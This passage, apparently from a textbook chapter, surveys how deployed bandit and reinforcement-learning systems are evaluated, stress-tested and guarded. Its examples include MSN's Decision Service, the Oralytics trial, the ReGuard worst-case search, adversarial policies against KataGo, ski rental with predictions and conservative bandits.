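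In a two-week A/B test, clicks on one part of the page rose by more than 25% compared with the editors' ordering, and clicks on another part with ten times the traffic rose by 5.3%. MSN made the system its default for logged-in users in early 2016.

The assumption of constant average rewards failed on this site. A policy that Agarwal and colleagues trained on one day's data earned 73% as many clicks on the second day as a policy trained that day, and 46% as many on the third. MSN therefore reset its learning rate daily so that new data would still affect the policy. On Puffer, by contrast, versions of Fugu up to 11 months old did as well as the one that Yan and colleagues retrained every day. How often a system needs to learn from new data depends on how quickly its surroundings change, which both teams had to measure.

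The most important guarantee for the Decision Service was that estimates made from its logs are right on average if the recorded probabilities are correct. Ordinary software can easily break this condition. For example, an editor may replace the learner's choice with breaking news. If the learner had picked its article with a probability of 2% and the log pairs that 2% with the editor's article, every click on the editor's article counts 50 times.

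Agarwal and colleagues added errors like this to MSN's data and compared each policy's estimated performance in training with its performance on later data from the same day.

| Error in the data | Ratio of the two estimates |
|---|---|
| None | within 5% of 1 |
| Part of users' browsing history missing | 1.2 |
| Clicks on popular articles arrive early | 1.3 |
| User details missing at decision time | 2.4 |
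| Overrides of 10% of choices | 3.0 |
| The chosen action included among the features | 8.7 |

The team had encountered all of these errors in practice except the early clicks. To avoid them, the service records each choice when it makes it and waits the same amount of time for every reward.

Another customer, the media company Complex, used its logs instead of another live test to choose a learner. It had started with epsilon-greedy, and it estimated from the logs that a version of bagging would get more clicks. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the guarantee for the estimates covers only fixed policies. Chapelle and Li had pointed out that it doesn't extend to learners that keep adapting, so they replayed visits instead.

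Microsoft later offered Personalizer, a cloud service for the same kind of decision. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in September 2023 and plans to retire it in October 2026, according to the company's *Personalizer frequently asked questions*.

### Messages about brushing teeth

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Participants get an electric toothbrush with sensors, and twice a day a learning algorithm decides whether to send them a message, such as feedback on their brushing. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), a pilot with 10 participants ran in spring 2023, and the main clinical trial followed that autumn with 70 participants for 70 days each.

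That makes 140 decisions per participant and 9,800 in all, about as many as in the running example. The designers had little earlier data to prepare with. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes an earlier study that recorded the brushing of 32 people for 28 days but sent them no messages. The designers could learn from it how people brush and how much they vary, but not how they respond to a message.

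*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) explains why Trella, Murphy and colleagues chose a form of Thompson sampling for contextual bandits. They wanted an algorithm that would be stable with little data, run unattended and produce data they could analyse afterwards.

The team chose a bandit for stability, because a method that also tries to learn how each message affects brushing days later needs more data. The bandit's simpler model can miss effects such as people growing tired of messages. The learner had to run unattended because it made decisions every day for months while new participants kept joining, and the team built an automatic system to monitor it. Randomizing the choices helped with the later analysis. If the chance of a message stays between 20% and 80%, for example, no result counts more than five times in an estimate of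 what another policy would have achieved. The team also used the trial's data to simulate the trial again and re-examine its design decisions.

A regret bound could contribute little at this scale. For two options and 140 decisions, UCB1's gap-independent bound is about 74, when a participant can lose at most 140. If the learner pooled the data from all 9,800 decisions, and everyone responded alike, the bound would still allow an average loss of 0.087 per decision, which may well be larger than the message's effect.

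## Finding a policy's worst cases and guarding against them

A live trial tests a policy only under the conditions that occur during the trial. Some researchers therefore search for conditions in which a policy fails. Others put the learned policy inside an algorithm that provably limits its losses.

### Searching for regret instead of low reward

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, describe ReGuard, a program that searches for network conditions in which a trained controller does badly. They applied it to three controllers trained by reinforcement learning: Pensieve, from the Puffer trial; Sage, which decides how fast a computer sends data over a network; and Park, which assigns incoming jobs to servers.

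A search for conditions with low reward mostly finds hopeless ones. Suppose a controller sends 0.9 megabits per second over a failing link that can carry 1, and 6 megabits per second over a link that can carry 100 but drops an occasional packet. A search for the lowest speed returns the failing link, where no controller could do much better. A search for the largest regret returns the fast link. ReGuard uses regret, which for a scenario e (a sequence of network conditions, one per step) is

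R(e) = J(best reference policy for e; e) − J(controller; e)

where J is a policy's expected total reward. The fast link resembles a real case. With high bandwidth and intermittent packet loss, Sage slowed down so sharply that its throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, a standard hand-written rule.

Nobody can compute the best possible policy for every scenario, so ReGuard runs several established rules under the same conditions and uses the best result instead. It compares Sage with BBR and two older rules, Cubic and NewReno. It compares Park with rules that send each job to the server that would finish it soonest, the one with the shortest queue, or the fastest one.

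A reinforcement learner runs the search. At each step it observes the system, picks the next bandwidth, loss rate or job, and receives a reward based on the controller's regret. The operator restricts it to realistic conditions, for example by capping the loss rate.

Pensieve's regret is harder to interpret. It is measured against a reference that tries every combination of quality levels for the next few chunks of video, using the connection speeds the search has already set for those chunks. No controller has those speeds in advance, so Pensieve could not have closed the gap completely.

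ReGuard also misses failures that the reference rules share. If BBR, Cubic and NewReno all perform about as badly as Sage, the regret is close to zero, so the search does not pursue that case.

### What a found failure proves

Hè and colleagues prove that the regret in the scenario that ReGuard returns is at least

(largest regret in any allowed scenario) − ε − δ

Here ε is how far the search falls short of the largest gap between the controller and the reference rules, and δ is how far the best of those rules falls short of the best reference policy in the true worst case.

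Suppose ReGuard finds a regret of 60. If ε is at most 5 and δ at most 10, the true worst case is at most 75. Without bounds on ε and δ, an operator knows only that the worst case is at least 60, because ReGuard found a scenario with that regret. Hè and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is conditional and don't claim that a reinforcement learning search always comes within a given ε of the maximum.

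ReGuard therefore gives a different kind of certificate from UCB1's bound, which puts an upper limit on regret in every instance. A large gap found by ReGuard proves that a controller has a serious weakness, but a small gap may mean either that the controller is robust or that the search was poor.

The table gives the average gaps that the search found. Pensieve's gaps are on a logarithmic scale, where each unit is a factor of ten.

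| Controller | Normal conditions | Best other search method | ReGuard | Share of the gap that the first override rules removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% | 80% |
| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% | 79% |
| Pensieve | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 | 85% |

Hè and colleagues report losses of 43% to 64% of what was achievable across all three controllers, but those percentages come only from Park and Sage. For Sage and Pensieve, random search found the largest gaps after ReGuard, ahead of three methods designed to find difficult conditions. A team without the resources for a search like ReGuard's can still learn a lot from random conditions if it compares the controller with a few standard rules on each one.

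### Override rules

ReGuard also uses the scenarios it finds to correct the controller. For each decision in a bad scenario, it compares the controller's action with the action of the rule that did best. It then labels the state "back off", "push harder" or "abstain" (leave the controller alone). Another program condenses these labels into short rules that depend only on what the controller can observe at that moment.

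Park shows what such a rule looks like. When a few large jobs came before a stream of small ones, Park sent 97% of the small jobs to slow servers, while the rule that picks the server with the earliest finishing time sent 81% of them to fast ones. One of the override rules flags a state as risky if all of the following hold:

- the job is small;
- slow Server 1 has a backlog;
- fast Server 9 would stay lightly loaded after taking the job;
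- the load is uneven across servers.

Other rules then list the servers that Park may use. If Park's choice is not on the list, the system picks the listed server that Park rates highest. "Small" and "lightly loaded" are defined relative to normal operation, so an engineer can read each rule and check whether it makes sense.

The rules also reduced the gap under normal conditions, by 19% to 36%. Retraining the controllers on difficult scenarios often widened that gap, and at worst made Sage's 15 times larger. A rule, unlike retraining, leaves the controller's behaviour unchanged in situations where the rule doesn't apply.

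The rules carried over unevenly to scenarios from other search methods, removing 98.5% of Sage's gap on one set but only 22% of Pensieve's gap on another. Hè and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected controllers and learned new rules from all the data so far. After three rounds, the average gap the search could find for Sage had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8%.

No theorem covers the protected controllers. The rules rely on the assumptions that at least one reference rule does well wherever the controller fails and that the current observation is enough to recognize the danger. The 3.8% figure comes from the same search method that supplied the rules.

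### An opponent that beats a superhuman Go program

Experiments with the board game Go show how misleading such a figure can be. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. They trained a new network, the attacker, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its moves but could not see the network's weights.

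Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the attacker won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack on the corrected program and found a different, more serious exploit. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually predicts that it will win with more than 99% confidence, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

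The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals. A ranking based on ordinary games would therefore put KataGo far above an opponent that nearly always defeats it. Many players had used KataGo since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of these exploits. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games.

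Go is too large for anyone to compute a program's exploitability exactly, but a trained attacker gives a lower bound on it, just as ReGuard gives a lower bound on worst-case regret.

### Defences that worked only against known attacks

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won almost no games. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, it won 47% of games, with KataGo searching at a level well above the superhuman threshold.

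Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker against the latest defender and training the defender against that attacker. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness. The table shows how often attackers beat each defended program.

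| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training from ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack that won 91% of games gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then exploits a rule against repeating positions. It doesn't use rings, and it took about 6% of the computing power spent on training the defender.

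The nine rounds did help. With enough search, each defender beat the attackers it had trained against in more than 95% of games. The newly trained attacker won only 4% of games when the final defender examined 4,096 positions per move, but the last attacker in the series won far more often even when the defender examined 65,536. Defending against one fixed attack took little computing power, but finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much.

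ReGuard alternates search and repair, as these nine rounds did, so a low gap in its own search isn't strong evidence that few failures remain. A stricter test would start a different search method from scratch against the protected controller. The comparison with Go does overstate the danger to a network controller in one respect, because a Go opponent chooses every move in order to win, whereas ordinary network conditions don't respond to a controller's weaknesses. A failure that requires a very unusual sequence of conditions may never happen.

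Researchers now commonly test game-playing policies by training opponents to beat them. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this with an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The opponents earned about 1.0 per round against a version of the agent with little training and about 0.25 against later versions. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against the best policy from every two-player method tested. Falling gains, as in Liar's Poker, suggest that an agent is improving, but they could also mean that the opponents are too weak to find its remaining flaws.

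### Renting skis with a prediction

Searching for a policy's bad cases cannot prove that it has none. Algorithms with predictions come with such a proof because they let a learned model influence a decision only within limits set by a theorem.

The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 per day or buy them for b, and doesn't know how many days the season will last. The usual measure is the competitive ratio, the largest ratio between an algorithm's cost and the cost with perfect foresight. Renting for b − 1 days and buying on day b has a competitive ratio of 2 − 1/b, and no deterministic rule can do better.

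Suppose a model predicts the number of days. The skier could trust it, buying at once if the prediction is at least b and always renting otherwise. If the skis cost 10, the prediction is 5 days and the season lasts 100, the skier pays 100 instead of 10. The ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, revised from a 2018 paper) uses a parameter λ between 0 and 1 to limit the damage from a bad prediction. A smaller λ means more trust in the prediction.

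- If the prediction is at least b, buy at the start of day λb.
- Otherwise, buy at the start of day b/λ.

In both cases, the algorithm rounds the day up to a whole number. If skis cost 10 and λ is 0.5, a skier who expects a long season buys on day 5 and pays 14 in total, including 4 in rent. That is 1.4 times the best possible cost of 10 if the season is long, and 2.8 times the best possible cost of 5 if it ends on day 5. A skier who expects a short season waits until day 20 to buy. If the season is long, that skier pays 29, or 2.9 times the best possible cost.

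In general, the cost is at most (1 + λ) times the optimum if the prediction is right and at most (1 + 1/λ) times the optimum if it is wrong.

| λ | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores the prediction) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

According to *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020), this trade-off is the best possible. Choosing the buying day at random improves both figures. If the skis are expensive compared with a day's rent, a λ of 0.5 gives expected ratios of about 1.27 and 2.54. The 2018 version slightly overstated this randomized algorithm's guarantee for wrong predictions, and the revision corrects it.

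The guarantee holds for any model, even a neural network that nobody understands, but whether to use the model still depends on its measured accuracy. Going by the bounds, a λ of 0.5 beats the fixed ratio of 2 on average only if the predictions are right more than two-thirds of the time, and a λ of 0.1 does so only if they are right more than 91% of the time. The guarantee exists only because the fallback rule, buying on day b, already has a proven ratio.

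A related approach learns which rule to use instead of relying on a prediction. Zeynali, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Data-driven Competitive Algorithms for Online Knapsack and Set Cover*, start with a family of rules that all have a worst-case guarantee and pick the one that did best on past data. For skis that cost 10, for example, every rule that buys between day 4 and day 30 costs at most four times the optimum. Past seasons can then be used to choose among these days, and the cost stays within four times the optimum even if those seasons are very unrepresentative.

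In a test on two months of data from an electric-vehicle charging station, the algorithm decided which cars to accept. It performed 13.7% better than the rule with the best worst-case guarantee, and did worse than that rule in only 3% of cases.

### Staying close to a baseline

A company that already has a decent policy may care less about the optimum than about not falling far below what it earns now. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study learners that must keep revenue above a fixed baseline throughout the run. In the usual form of this constraint, which *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives, the learner's total expected reward after every round t must be at least

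(1 − α) × t × (baseline's reward per round)

where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to risk. In each round, the algorithm asks an ordinary learner such as UCB for a suggestion. It follows the suggestion only if the total would stay above the limit even on a pessimistic estimate of the suggested arm. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

Suppose the baseline yields a reward of 0.5 per round and α is 0.1, so the learner must average at least 0.45 per round. Each baseline round adds 0.05 to the learner's margin, and trying an unknown arm that might yield nothing could use up 0.45. The learner must therefore play the baseline nine times before its first experiment. With α at 0.01, it must play the baseline 99 times.

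The total reward lost to the constraint depends on how quickly the learner becomes confident in the new arm. Suppose the new arm's true mean reward is 0.6, and the learner's pessimistic estimate is the arm's average minus UCB1's bonus at round 10,000. If the averages are typical, the learner needs about 610 rounds of the baseline before it can play the new arm freely. It loses 0.1 in each of those rounds, or about 61 in total. With α at 0.01, it needs about 8,800 baseline rounds and loses about 880, compared with 1,000 if it never tried the new arm over 10,000 rounds.

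These figures are consistent with Lattimore's result that a constant regret bound for one arm forces linear regret when another arm is better, because the constraint allows a loss that grows with time. If α is 0.1, the allowed loss is 500 over 10,000 rounds. The limit is strict early in the run and loose later, when the learner should no longer need it.

Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm is almost optimal when rewards are random. If an adversary sets the rewards, the constraint appears to add more regret, at least for the algorithm they analyze.

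The guard depends on an accurate figure for the baseline's expected reward. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) first assumes that the expected rewards of the baseline's actions are known, which is often reasonable for a company with years of records, and then covers the case where the learner has to estimate them. If customers' tastes change and the baseline now earns less than the records suggest, playing it adds less to the margin than the algorithm assumes.

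The baseline must also remain available as a fallback. In problems with states, switching back to it may not restore the margin immediately, because the learner may already have put the system in a worse state. In the hallway with two doors, staying put is safe until the learner goes through one of them. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* points out that no learner can guarantee that it will never do worse than the baseline.

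### A master over several learners

A company may have several learning algorithms and not know which one suits its problem. *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (2016) studies a master algorithm that picks one of them in each round and follows that algorithm's choice. An obvious master is EXP3 with the algorithms as its arms. For two algorithms and 10,000 rounds, EXP3's bound guarantees that the master earns at most about 310 less than the better algorithm.

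But the comparison is with how each learner performs during that run, and a learner that the master seldom picks gets little data. Suppose learner A always earns 0.5, while learner B earns 0.3 until the master has picked it 2,000 times and 0.9 afterwards. On its own, B would earn 7,800 over 10,000 rounds. EXP3 gradually shifts towards A because A is earning more, and it picks B only about 800 times in all. B therefore never improves, and the company earns about 4,840.

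This is the difference between external regret and policy regret, because what B earns depends on how often the master has picked it before. The paper proves that in general no master can have a useful regret bound, even if one of the learners would have constant regret on its own.

The paper's solution, CORRAL, assumes that the learners are stable, which roughly means that a learner's regret doesn't grow too fast when it receives feedback less often. CORRAL also explores the learners more actively than EXP3 does. Its regret bound is then similar to that of the best learner in the group, but if every learner gets stuck, CORRAL does too.

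### Three guarantees at once

Regret against a trusted baseline can be almost constant if the learner sees the outcome of every option after each round, as an investor does. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, use this to combine three guarantees in an algorithm called COMPASS-Hedge. With A options and T rounds, and ignoring constants, its regret is at most

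- (ln T)² against the baseline, in every environment;
- √(T ln A) × (ln T)² against the best fixed option, even if an adversary sets the losses;
- ln A × (ln T)² / gap if the losses are random and independent from round to round.

According to Hu and colleagues, earlier algorithms that did not know the gaps in advance achieved at most two of three goals, which were safety against the baseline, safety against an adversary, and good performance on easy problems. Some were safe against the baseline and an adversary but slow on easy problems. Others did well on easy and adversarial problems but could lose about √T against the baseline.

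COMPASS-Hedge mixes the baseline with Hedge, a standard learner that favours options with low total losses so far. It starts close to the baseline and gives Hedge more weight as evidence builds that the baseline is worse. How far it moves toward Hedge depends on an estimate of its regret, which it doubles whenever the observed losses exceed the current estimate. It requires no advance knowledge of the gap, the number of rounds or whether an adversary is involved.

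The baseline bound becomes useful after far fewer rounds than the adversarial bound, which compares the learner with the best option. With two options and all constants set to 1, the loss relative to the baseline is at most about 85 over 10,000 rounds. The adversarial bound over the same period is about 7,100, or 0.71 per round, when no learner can lose more than 1 per round. Over a million rounds, the adversarial bound falls to 0.16 per round.

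The guarantee also holds only if the environment doesn't react too strongly to the learner. Over any stretch of n rounds, the total effect of the learner's past choices on average losses must be at most proportional to √n. An opponent that adds a loss each time the learner switches options can violate this condition.

Hu and colleagues give a standard medical treatment as an example of a baseline, but a doctor sees only how a patient responds to the treatment given. In that setting Lattimore's trade-off applies, and nearly constant regret against the baseline means much larger regret against the other options. COMPASS-Hedge also takes the baseline as given, so if the baseline is poor, the first guarantee provides little assurance.

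### Two algorithms with opposite weaknesses

In some problems an option improves with use. Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, give the example of choosing settings for a neural network. Each arm is one setting, each play trains the network with that setting a little longer, and the reward is its accuracy so far. They assume each play raises the reward by no more than the previous play did. The goal is to find the arm with the highest reward after T plays.

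There were two known approaches, and each fails on problems that the other handles.

Random round robin picks an arm at random and plays it until its reward falls below a line that rises steadily towards the best possible final reward. It then moves to another arm. Suppose there are 100 arms, the best always gives 1, and each of the others rises steadily to 0.5 halfway through the run and then stays there. The algorithm has time for only two arms, so at least 98% of the time it misses the best one and ends with an arm that gives half as much. A UCB-style algorithm samples all the arms and finds the best one.

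Now suppose all 100 arms start identical, rising by 1/T per play, but 99 of them stop at 0.01 while the best one keeps rising to 1. Over 10,000 rounds, the UCB-style algorithm divides its plays evenly, so each arm gets 100 plays and reaches 0.01. The arms' rewards are still identical at that point, so the algorithm may choose an arm worth a hundredth of the best. With k arms, random round robin guarantees an expected reward of at least about 1/√k of the best, or a tenth here, ignoring constants.

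Blum and colleagues combine the two. In a first stage lasting up to half the run, their hybrid computes a range for each arm's final reward. The lower end is the arm's current reward, and the upper end assumes that the last increase repeats in every remaining round. With 400 rounds left, an arm at 0.3 that last rose by 0.001 can reach at most 0.7. If one arm's lower end exceeds every other arm's upper end, the hybrid commits to that arm. If no arm meets this condition by the end of the first stage, the hybrid switches to random round robin.

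The hybrid finds the best arm whenever half the run is enough to narrow all the ranges to a third of the difference between the best and second-best final rewards. On all other problems, it keeps the guarantee of about 1/√k, but weaker by a constant factor because the fallback has only the remaining rounds.

Corralling can't simply replace this hybrid, which switches at a fixed time. Blum and colleagues show that in this setting, choosing among even a finite set of algorithms may be impossible without further assumptions.

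The hybrid's fallback requires the number of rounds and an estimate of the best arm's final reward. Blum and colleagues describe a way for random round robin to learn that reward during the run, but this weakens its guarantee by a factor of about ln k. Both stages also assume diminishing returns. If a network's accuracy stalls and then jumps, the upper end of its range is too low, and the hybrid can commit to the wrong setting in the first stage.
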